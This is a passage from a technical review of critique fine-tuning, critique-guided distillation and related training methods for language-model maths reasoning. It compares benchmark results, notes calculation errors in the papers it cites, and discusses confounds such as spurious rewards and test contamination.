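| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT, original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT, verified answers | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| CFT | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

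CFT beat the best SFT set by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. AIME24 and AMC23 have only 70 questions between them but supply a third of the average. They do not explain the result, since CFT's lead grows to 4.6, 11.2 and 7.1 points without them. Wang and colleagues selected each model's best checkpoint on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Excluding MATH as well gives leads of 2.6, 11.8 and 7.2 points. The selection rule was the same for SFT, so it cannot account for much of the difference either.

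On Qwen2.5-7B, part of CFT's lead comes from SFT lowering the model's scores. The model scored 85.4 on GSM8K before training and between 59.5 and 77.4 after SFT, depending on which answers it was trained on, while CFT raised the score to 88.8. Even training on GPT-4o's answers lowered its MATH score from 49.8 to 45.5. Training on mostly correct solutions is unlikely to have reduced the model's mathematical ability. Format is a more plausible cause, because GPT-4o's answers ended with a line beginning "Answer:", whereas the test prompt asked for the answer in a box. CFT doesn't teach the model a new way to lay out solutions, so it may have left the existing layout intact. However, the same GPT-4o answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score from 55.4 to 73.2, so any such effect depends on the model.

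All the runs used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Limozin and colleagues raised an SFT baseline by more than five points through better settings alone, so tuning the learning rate for each method might have narrowed the gap.

The CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did well against Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned model, which used 2.5 million examples. The CFT model averaged 48.1 over seven maths and science tests, compared with 44.6 for the developer's model, and it scored higher on IFEval and MT-Bench. The developer's model scored higher on MATH, with 83.6 against 80.2. CFT's largest leads, about eight points each, were on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which fits the broader range of subjects in WebInstruct.

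### Changing the data, teacher and length

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with NuminaMath and with MetaMathQA, a set of reworked problems from GSM8K and MATH.

| Source of questions and answers | SFT on original answers | CFT |
|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | 35.1 | 57.1 |
| MetaMathQA | 37.5 | 53.3 |
| NuminaMath | 47.3 | 53.2 |

CFT depends much less than SFT on the quality of the original answers, so the 22-point gap on WebInstruct reflects the quality of those answers as much as the effect of critiques. On NuminaMath, where SFT had better solutions to imitate, the gap is 5.9 points, and most of it comes from CFT solving four more problems on AIME24 and five more on AMC23. On the four larger tests, CFT leads by only 2.4 points.

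The source of the criticised answers made little difference. CFT averaged 57.1 with WebInstruct's answers and 55.1 with answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. The teacher mattered more, as the average fell to 52.0 when the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques. Wang and colleagues compare this with 40.4 for SFT on verified answers, but SFT on GPT-4o's answers reached 50.4, so the weaker teacher's critiques were only slightly more useful than the stronger teacher's answers.

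Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, retested the published CFT model on five maths tests and measured an average of 48.9, close to the 50.2 that Wang and colleagues had reported. With critiques by S1.1-32B, a weaker teacher, CFT's five scores average 42.2. (The paper prints 46.9, which does not match the individual scores.)

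Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so CFT could have benefited simply from more training text. To check this, Wang and colleagues selected critiques about as long as the SFT answers. CFT then averaged 55.2, compared with 50.4 for SFT on GPT-4o's answers, so length accounts for about two points of CFT's original 6.7-point lead.

Adding good solutions to the critiques did not help. The researchers used 50,000 examples from AceMath, a large maths SFT dataset:

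| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| AceMath SFT | 49.7 |
| CFT, then AceMath SFT | 51.6 |
| CFT and AceMath SFT mixed | 54.8 |
| CFT | 57.1 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two objectives conflict. The result is also consistent with SFT shifting the model towards AceMath's way of writing solutions, regardless of its earlier training. After the second stage, the model was much closer to the AceMath model than to the CFT model.

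### Cost compared with RL

CFT brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 50.2 on five maths tests. SimpleRL-Zero, which applies RL directly to the same base model, reached 48.9, and SimpleRL, which adds a distillation stage before RL, reached 50.9. The RL runs took 1,152 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for CFT.

The 8 hours don't include generating the 50,000 critiques with GPT-4o. For a related method with 100,000 examples, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues put data generation at about 40 GPU-hours and training at 8, so generating the data can easily take more compute than training on it. The total would still be far less than RL uses. But CFT needs a capable teacher, while SimpleRL-Zero needs only problems with known answers. SimpleRL-Zero also did better on AIME24, the hardest test, solving ten problems to the CFT model's six, though chance could explain the difference.

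### What the model learns from a critique

A critique of a wrong answer often includes the right one. In the mitosis example, the critique, written by a stronger model, includes the fact that meiosis produces eggs and sperm. Training on it can teach the model that fact as well as how to find mistakes, so CFT may work partly as ordinary distillation.

SFT on GPT-4o's answers is the best available control for this, because the same teacher wrote the training text for both methods. CFT still scored higher on all three base models. But the control does not isolate the effect of judging, because the two methods also differ in their prompts and answer formats, and CFT gives the model a draft solution.

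Results with different critics are consistent with distillation. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on their own critiques with models fine-tuned on critiques by DeepSeek-R1. When correcting another model's answers on AIME 2024, the self-taught critic raised accuracy from 23.3% to 33.3%, and the R1-trained critic raised it to 40.0%. The two critics differ by only two problems, but the models fine-tuned on R1's critiques also scored highest when solving problems themselves.

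Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found errors in about 20%, including missed mistakes and correct steps marked as wrong. The true share may be higher, since one of their own corrections contains an error. In a problem about finding the roots of (43/5)x² + 5x + 28/5, they fault the critique for accepting a bad simplification at the end but keep its value of 238 for 4*ac*, which is actually 192.64. CFT produced its gains despite these errors. Either the accurate critiques were enough, or the exact content of each critique matters less than the theory of deeper analysis implies.

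Wang and colleagues found that having a CFT-trained model check its own answers lowered its MATH score at every temperature they tried. If CFT had taught the model to find mistakes, it should have been able to improve its answers by checking them. They tested two methods. In one, the model wrote a solution, a critique and, if necessary, a correction in a single response. In the other, it judged its solution separately and started again after a negative verdict, up to eight times. At a temperature of 0.1, direct answers scored 78.8%, the single response 77.2% and the repeated attempts 77.9%.

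The model's verdicts were unreliable even on easy questions. On a problem about counting the ways to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses, it accepted its own wrong answer of 1, and on another attempt it rejected the correct answer, 16. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained by SFT judged solutions to AIME 2025 problems more accurately than untrained models did, but their feedback barely helped another model correct its answers.

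These failures suggest that CFT does not teach a model to find errors reliably. It may still improve how the model works through a problem, without making it good at judging finished solutions.

### Models that improve with random rewards

The highest CFT scores come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and this model can improve greatly with training that contains almost no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it with GRPO and deliberately bad rewards. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

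| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Agreement with an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the effect to a behaviour learned in pretraining. The model often writes its solution as computer code, without running the code, and these solutions tend to be more accurate. Under spurious rewards, their share rose from 65% to over 90%. GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours behaviour that is already common, even when the reward is random. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from spurious rewards.

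Training may not be necessary. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post on the same project, an irrelevant prompt raises the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the standard Qwen prompt.

Another possible cause is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers.

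Memorised test problems cannot fully explain why spurious rewards help. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, models how such rewards can help without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used prompts with a maths instruction followed by random tokens, and decided each reward by coin toss. This raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems. The outcome was very different without the instruction. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

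CFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score by 24.8 points, not much more than training with random rewards did on MATH-500. The two experiments measured the starting model separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a gain of this size on this model is poor evidence that the model learned new mathematics. CFT may mostly have brought out abilities the model already had.

This objection matters less for the comparison with SFT, since both methods started from the same model, than for how far the gains extend to other models. CFT raised scores over the untrained model by 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average maths score barely changed. The LLaMA model differs from the others in more than its family, since it had already learned to follow instructions.

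A direct test of whether the content of the critiques matters would pair each question with a critique of an unrelated answer. If the model still improved, the content would not be the cause. Wang and colleagues did not run this control.

### Critiques of a single problem

A later experiment comes close to such a test by removing nearly all the variety from the questions. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques of solutions to one problem. The problem gives the wind's pressure on a sail at one speed and asks what speed would produce another pressure. Ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models wrote critiques of every solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained.

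The SFT baselines used either 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven teachers, or about 41,000 ordinary maths examples, while RL used one problem. The averages cover MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, with 32 runs on each of the three smallest tests.

| Model | Before training | SFT, one problem | SFT, 41,000 examples | RL, one problem | CFT, one problem |
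|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

CFT on the 7B model took about 5 GPU-hours, again without the cost of the critiques, and RL took more than 120.

The scores before training are probably too low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 32.2 for the untrained 7B model on the same six tests, which reduces CFT's gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. The table also shows the result from the best of four training problems. The other three gave averages of 36.3, 37.9 and 38.7, so the mean over all four is 38.8, slightly below the RL result.

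CFT on one problem about wind gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the benefit of CFT on the full dataset of 50,000 questions. On the five tests that both papers report, the model averaged 47.7 after training on the one problem and 50.2 after training on the full dataset. Its Minerva Math score rose from 17.3 to 40.4 with the one problem and from 13.6 to 42.3 with the full dataset. The papers used different teachers and test set-ups, so the 2.5-point gap between the averages is not exact. One problem cannot teach much mathematics, so the main effect of CFT on this model must be to draw out abilities from pretraining or to put its answers into a form that the scoring program accepts.

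The critique prompt may help with the format of answers, because it required the teachers to correct any wrong solution and put the final answer in the box that maths tests usually require.

The critiques were not always sound. The paper's sample critique reviews a solution that gives the cube root of 2048 as 12, when it is about 12.7. The critique calls this correct and, as a check, calculates 1728 × 4 / 256 as 32, when the result is 27. It only imitates checking, but it passed the filter meant to remove incorrect critiques.

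Variety in the solutions seems to matter. When all 100 solutions came from one model instead of ten, the average fell from 42.2 to 37.6 or 38.7, depending on which model wrote them. But the spread between training problems is just as large, and the one-model versions used only the wind problem.

Wang, Nie and colleagues also tried three logic tasks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On DisambiguationQA, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, the model scored 5.0% before training. CFT on one problem from that task raised the score to 24.2%, while CFT on one problem about causes and effects raised it to 25.0%, and on one about calculating times to 28.3%. Since problems from other tasks worked as well as the task's own, the model was learning something general, such as how to set out its reasoning and give an answer. SFT on one problem never raised the score above 11.7%.

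The effect is not limited to Qwen models, but it is much smaller on Llama, which gained 4.2 points. The method also gave mixed results on models that were already strong at reasoning.

### Critique training without a teacher

If CFT works only because the critiques carry a teacher's knowledge, a model should gain nothing from learning to judge solutions without one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with RL in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The model solved maths problems, then judged whether its solutions were correct. It never saw a teacher's text, and it was rewarded only for correct verdicts, not for correct solutions. Half the solutions in each batch were correct, so the model could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

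| Model | RL on solving: accuracy | RL on judging: accuracy | RL on solving: tokens | RL on judging: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained with RL to judge solutions did about as well on six maths tests as models trained with RL to solve problems. Training to solve was less useful for judging. It left the 1.5B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions at 46%, while training to judge raised it to 62%. Unlike the CFT model, the models trained to judge could also use their verdicts at test time to improve a majority vote among several answers. Rewarding correct verdicts may therefore teach judgment better than imitating critiques does.

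The solutions were also much shorter after training on judging. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model recognizing mistakes better, which would save it from pointless checking. But their main comparison omits accuracy and length before training, so it is unclear whether judging shortened the solutions or RL on solving lengthened them.

Programming gives a less favourable result. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, rewarded models for correctly judging whether a program solves a problem. The labels came from running tests, and the programs came from a model that was no better at these problems than the one in training. They replaced part of an ordinary RL dataset with such examples and trained Qwen3-4B:

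| Share of judging examples | Average on coding tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

Including a small share of judgments in the training helped, but training only on judgments left the model slightly worse than before. Ruan and colleagues suspect that it got better at evaluating programs but worse at writing them. They chose checkpoints by their scores on LiveCodeBench, which is also one of the tests in the average. Without that test, the advantage of the 20% mixture over ordinary RL drops from 1.5 points to 1.2. On four logic tasks that involve no programming, the mixture led by 4.0 points.

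Self-critique again did not help at test time. The model wrote ten programs for each problem and judged each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most positive verdicts did not raise the score. Ruan and colleagues think the benefit comes from checks the model makes while reasoning, before it has a final answer.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) returns to the ordinary SFT loss. Qwen3.5-4B tries to fix a bug in a software project, reads the available test results and writes an explanation of what went right or wrong. Training applies the loss only to the explanation, with the attempt as context, as in CFT.

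After 20 updates, the model solved 49.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The difference is only six tasks, but Light and colleagues' method took about half as long as GRPO for the same number of updates. Training with their method also made 32% of the model's earlier correct steps and 21% of its earlier incorrect steps more probable, even though neither kind was a training target. Under GRPO, 44% of correct steps and 45% of incorrect ones became more probable.

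With the explanations, the model could start learning even on tasks where the original model had failed all 64 attempts, though success rates on two such tasks reached only 1.75% and 3.29%. The model had no teacher, but test results gave it information that a model lacks when judging its own maths solution.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a teacher's corrections are the only useful part of critique training. But all three used Qwen models, so they do not show how much of the benefit depends on Qwen's pretraining.

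## Training a model to use critiques

CFT trains a model to write critiques. Critiques can also be used to improve answers, and researchers were training models on such improved answers years before CFT. Critique-guided distillation (CGD) shows the model the critique as well during training, with a corrected answer as the target. On two models that had already been fine-tuned, CGD raised maths scores more than CFT or imitation of a teacher did, although much of its lead over imitation came from a handful of competition problems.

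### Revisions as training targets

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, taught GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts using only 100 pieces of written feedback. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 drafted each summary, the researchers commented on it, and the model wrote 20 revisions. They used a text-similarity model to pick the revision closest in meaning to the comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone. Human judges preferred the new model's summaries to those written by the posters 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised drafts. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points.

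In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), the group repeated the experiment with 5,000 drafts and paid annotators. The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which were a harder standard to beat. The model trained on revisions won 31.3% of comparisons with these summaries, the model trained on the annotators' summaries won 28.9%, and the model trained on drafts won 27.3%. The gap between the top two is within its likely error.

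Much of the improvement in the revisions didn't depend on the feedback. Judges preferred a revision to its draft 63.9% of the time when the model had seen feedback, and 59.4% when it had only been told to improve the draft.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human comments with the model's own. They gave a helpful model prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model replied, then criticised and rewrote its reply four times, each time using a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote critiques first than when they skipped them, but critiques made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were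 often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were usually still less harmful than the original replies.

### How CGD works

In these earlier methods, the feedback affected only the wording of the target, and the model in training never saw it. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues put it in the training input. The student first answers a question *x* with a response *y*. The teacher writes a critique *c* of that response, then a corrected answer *ŷ*. Training minimises the usual loss on the corrected answer:

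$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y, c, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

One training question asks for the mass of nitride ions that contain 2.408 × 10²⁴ electrons. The student divides by 7, the number of electrons in a neutral nitrogen atom, and gets about 80 grams. The critique explains that a nitride ion has 10 electrons and calculates the mass as 5.6 grams. The corrected answer gives the same calculation in steps.

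This critique misses a second mistake, a tenfold error in the student's multiplication. It also reveals the result, although the teacher was told not to give the full answer, so a model that reads the critique can copy the final number without calculating anything.

At test time the model receives only the question. The loss has no term for answering from the question alone, so it is not obvious why CGD should improve such answers.

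### Maths results

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained two student models for one pass over 100,000 WebInstruct questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, and S1.1-3B, a small reasoning model from the Qwen family, learned from S1.1-32B. The table gives average accuracy across MATH-500, Minerva Math, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and AMC23.

| Training | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | S1.1-3B |
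|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| SFT, original answers | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| SFT, teacher's answers | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| CFT, same teacher | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| CFT, GPT-4o's critiques | 43.5 | – |
| CGD | 46.9 | 46.1 |

(The paper prints 35.4 for the untrained S1.1-3B, but its five scores average 39.7.)

Here, CFT had no advantage over imitating a teacher. It scored 2.2 points below SFT trained on the teacher's answers with LLaMA and 2.8 points below with S1.1, whereas in the original experiments it led by at least 3.5 points on every model. Even with GPT-4o's critiques, it only matched SFT on LLaMA. The original experiments used base models, so CFT may suit them better than models that already have a settled way of answering. One sample response supports this. The CFT model was asked to put "True" or "False" in a box, but it wrote a long analysis that ended "Conclusion: right", as a critique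 would. A program that looks for the boxed answer would mark this wrong.

The training questions matter too. When trained on 100,000 questions from MetaMathQA, LLaMA scored 45.5 with CFT, 43.4 with SFT on the teacher's answers, and 47.0 with CGD. CFT was also more sensitive to the learning rate than CGD. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues raised it fivefold, to the rate used in the original CFT experiments, LLaMA's average over six tests fell from 39.3 to 30.1 with CFT and from 44.8 to 42.2 with CGD.

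CGD beats SFT on the teacher's answers by 3.2 points on LLaMA and 4.3 on S1.1. About half of each lead comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which CGD solved four more problems on LLaMA and five more on S1.1. Without that test, the leads are 1.6 and 2.3 points. On three broader tests (TheoremQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro), CGD averaged 36.7 on LLaMA, compared with 31.9 for SFT, but the two tied on S1.1. CGD also beat CFT by about three points on Mixtral-8x7B and OLMo-2-7B, but the published results for those models don't include SFT on teacher answers.

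A teacher that was much better at maths helped the student only slightly more. S1.1-32B averages 78.9 on the five maths tests and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct averages 66.3, but LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 48.0 with S1.1-32B as its teacher and 46.9 with LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers replaced GSM8K with AIME24:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|
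| None | – | 27.8 |
| CFT | GPT-4o | 48.9 |
| CFT | S1.1-32B | 42.2 |
| CGD | S1.1-32B | 49.0 |
| CGD | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50.4 |

With S1.1-32B as the teacher for both, CGD leads CFT by 6.8 points. The paper's CFT average of 46.9 is incorrect and implies a lead of only 2.1. Most of the gap comes from Minerva Math, where CGD scored 48.5 and CFT 27.9. CGD with Claude and CFT with GPT-4o are practically tied, since two AMC23 problems and one AIME24 problem account for the whole difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improves greatly when trained with random rewards, so the rise of more than 20 points over the untrained model is weak evidence for any particular method.

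### Does the content of the critique matter?

To find out, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained LLaMA on about 10,000 problems with three kinds of critique. The student's answers and the corrected answers stayed the same. One version had the real critiques, another had critiques taken from unrelated problems, and the third always had the same text: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The results are means and standard deviations over three random seeds:

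| Critique | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 31.7 ± 1.4 | 12.2 ± 1.9 | 85.5 ± 0.2 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 ± 0.5 | 18.3 ± 1.7 | 6.7 ± 0.0 | 85.6 ± 0.1 |
| Generic | 54.0 ± 0.4 | 26.7 ± 1.4 | 7.8 ± 1.9 | 85.7 ± 0.1 |

On the first three tests, relevant critiques beat generic ones by more than the variation between runs. The AMC23 figures correspond to 12, 13 and 13 problems solved with relevant critiques and 10, 11 and 11 with generic ones. On AIME24, the counts are 3, 4 and 4 against 2, 2 and 3. This suggests that the benefit is repeatable on these questions, though it amounts to one or two problems per run on the two competitions. The variation between runs does not measure how well the benefit would carry over to other problems.

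Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant critiques are worse than generic ones. The AMC23 scores clearly support this, with a gap of more than three problems. On AIME24 the gap is a third of a problem, too small to be evidence either way. The gap of 0.7 points on MATH-500 is only slightly larger than the spreads of 0.5 and 0.4, so three runs of each version are too few to show whether the difference is real.

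Most of the improvement on MATH-500 did not require informative critiques. LLaMA scored 50.6 before training and gained 4.9 points when trained with real critiques, compared with 3.4 points when trained with the generic sentence. On AMC23 and AIME24, the generic sentence produced about half the gain that real critiques did.

Removing the critique altogether had a larger effect. The paper reports a relative drop of "up to 114%" on AMC23, but a score can't fall by more than 100%, so this must mean that the score with critiques was 114% higher than without them. If this refers to the main LLaMA result of 37.5%, the model solved 15 problems with critiques and 7 without them, which is fewer than the untrained model solved. Training a model to correct a flawed answer without a critique may therefore do harm.

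### Why a missing critique could still help

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the habit of correcting itself. After CGD, LLaMA solved five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at temperature 0, up from one, and its solutions were 4.4 times as long. But CGD trained the model on detailed solutions by a stronger model, and imitating those could also make its solutions longer. The paper compares their length only with that of the untrained model's solutions, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

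With 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once and the CGD model 37.8%. Like some of the reweighted losses, CGD seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The sample outputs show little sign of careful checking. One question is whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) can have nine points with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 lines respectively. The CGD model correctly answers yes, but its construction joins the three points that should have one line each into a triangle, which gives them two each.

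Another possibility is that CGD works partly as DFT does, by reducing the influence of tokens the student would not have predicted. On 500 examples, the trained model's gradient was 27% smaller with the critique in the input than without it. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the critique makes learning more direct. It also follows from the loss, because a critique that contains "5.6 grams" makes that number more likely in the answer, and NLL gives likely tokens less weight. That explanation would fit the poor results with irrelevant critiques, which don't make the right tokens more likely.

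A direct test would be to train the student to write the same corrected answers from the question alone, as Scheurer and colleagues did with their revisions. The SFT baseline does not do this because it trains on answers that the teacher wrote without seeing the student's attempt.

Research on RL also gives reason to doubt that learning to use feedback automatically improves first attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for both a first answer and a revision made after feedback. The revisions improved, but the first answers barely did.

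Their remedy is to train the model to produce its revised answer *y*₁ from the original question *x* alone. The update follows

$$\big(R(y_1)-\bar{R}_0\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$$

where *R* is the reward and R̄₀ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and all eight are correct after feedback. Comparing the revisions with their own average would give a difference of zero and teach the model nothing. Compared with the first attempts, each revision is 0.75 better, so training makes it more likely. This method outperformed ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

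Other recent methods also keep the feedback out of the student's input. In SDPO, as *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, the student answers without feedback. A teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the feedback and assigns new probabilities to the same tokens, and the student learns to match them. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains the teacher to make better use of the feedback.

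*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports modest gains on agent tasks when only the teacher sees the feedback, and proposes also training the model to predict that feedback. Song and colleagues likewise found that predicting critiques helped as an additional objective. CFT uses much the same objective, but as the only one.

### Critique and revision at test time

A model that has learned to use critiques could also write its own before giving a final answer. CFT-trained models performed worse when they did this. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more success by training on the whole sequence of critique and revision.

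Xu and colleagues started from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which write long chains of thought. When asked to criticise its own solutions to AIME24 problems, the 7B model never produced an informative critique, and the 32B model did so in 8.5% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples. In most of these, the input is a question and a summary of an earlier solution, and the target is a critique followed by a new solution. The teacher was given the correctness of the earlier answer when it wrote the critique, and the researchers discarded revisions that were still wrong. The remaining examples are ordinary solutions. When these were left out, the 7B model lost most of its gain.

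At test time the model solves the problem, then critiques its summary. If it judges the answer correct, it stops. Otherwise it writes a new solution, up to three times for the 7B model and once for the 32B model. The averages below cover AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and GPQA.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the same problems | Double-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.1 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
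| 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 75.4 |

GPQA inflates Double-Checker's result for the 7B model. The untrained model scored 20.7% on it, below the 25% expected from guessing, although *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* reports 47.1% for the same model with a different sampling method. Double-Checker raised the score to 44.4%, probably more by reducing unusable answers than by improving the model's grasp of science. Without GPQA, its lead over SFT falls from 8.0 points to 4.9. For the 32B model, the lead is about four points with or without GPQA.

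The two models also improved in different ways. On AIME24, the 7B model's first answers scored 57.3%, about the same as before training, but three rounds of revision raised its score to about 66%. Training raised the 32B model's first-answer score from 72.1% to 77.7%, and revision added only two more points.

Three rounds of revision raised the 7B model's output on AIME24 from 13,500 tokens per problem to 24,900. A fairer baseline would let the SFT model generate the same number of tokens, for example by taking a majority vote among several answers.

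*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* dispenses with the teacher. In its self-critique fine-tuning, the model solves problems and criticises its own solutions, and training uses only the critiques that reach the correct answer. The loss is the same as in CFT. The main results measure direct answers, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA with 16 attempts per question:

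| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Before training | SFT on own correct solutions | SFT on own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

The gains are smaller than Double-Checker's, but they require no extra tokens for revision at test time. Training the 7B model on its own long critiques raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.6% to 60.2%, while training it on the short WebInstruct critiques used for CFT lowered the score to 44.8%. Evidently, training on short answers or critiques can damage a model that depends on long reasoning.

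In the correction test described earlier, the self-taught 7B critic raised the accuracy of another model's AIME 2024 answers from 23.3% to 33.3%. It fixed four answers and spoiled one, whereas before training it had fixed one and spoiled two. A further stage of RL, in which GPT-4o graded the model's reflections, brought the accuracy to 50.0%. Yet the same models solved 60.2% and 63.1% of these problems from scratch, so ignoring the other model's answers would have worked better than correcting them.

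## Training on right and wrong responses together

While a critique describes an error in words, a contrastive objective directly lowers the probability of a wrong response and raises that of a right one. Ordinary SFT cannot single out wrong responses because it lowers the probability of every alternative to the annotated response, right or wrong, as in the earlier example of the quadratic equation.

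### Unlikelihood training

The simplest remedy is to name the bad tokens. Welleck and colleagues did this in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position they chose a set *C* of unwanted tokens and added a second loss to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} - \alpha\sum_{t}\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

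The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The unwanted tokens were those that had already appeared in the text, except for the correct next token, so nobody had to label them. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) also describes a version for longer passages where the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises tokens that belong to a repeated phrase.

The penalty lowers an unwanted token's logit in proportion to its probability and raises the other tokens' logits by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that after "It is" the model gives a probability of 0.1 to "42", 0.3 to "forty-two" and 0.6 to the unwanted token, "43". The penalty lowers the logit of "43" by 0.6 and raises those of both right answers, "42" by 0.15 and "forty-two" by 0.45. If "44" replaced "forty-two", that wrong answer would gain three times as much as "42". The method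 keeps the NLL term for the right token because lowering one error can strengthen another.

Repetition is easy to locate, but a program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem cannot pick out the faulty token.

### Direct Preference Optimization

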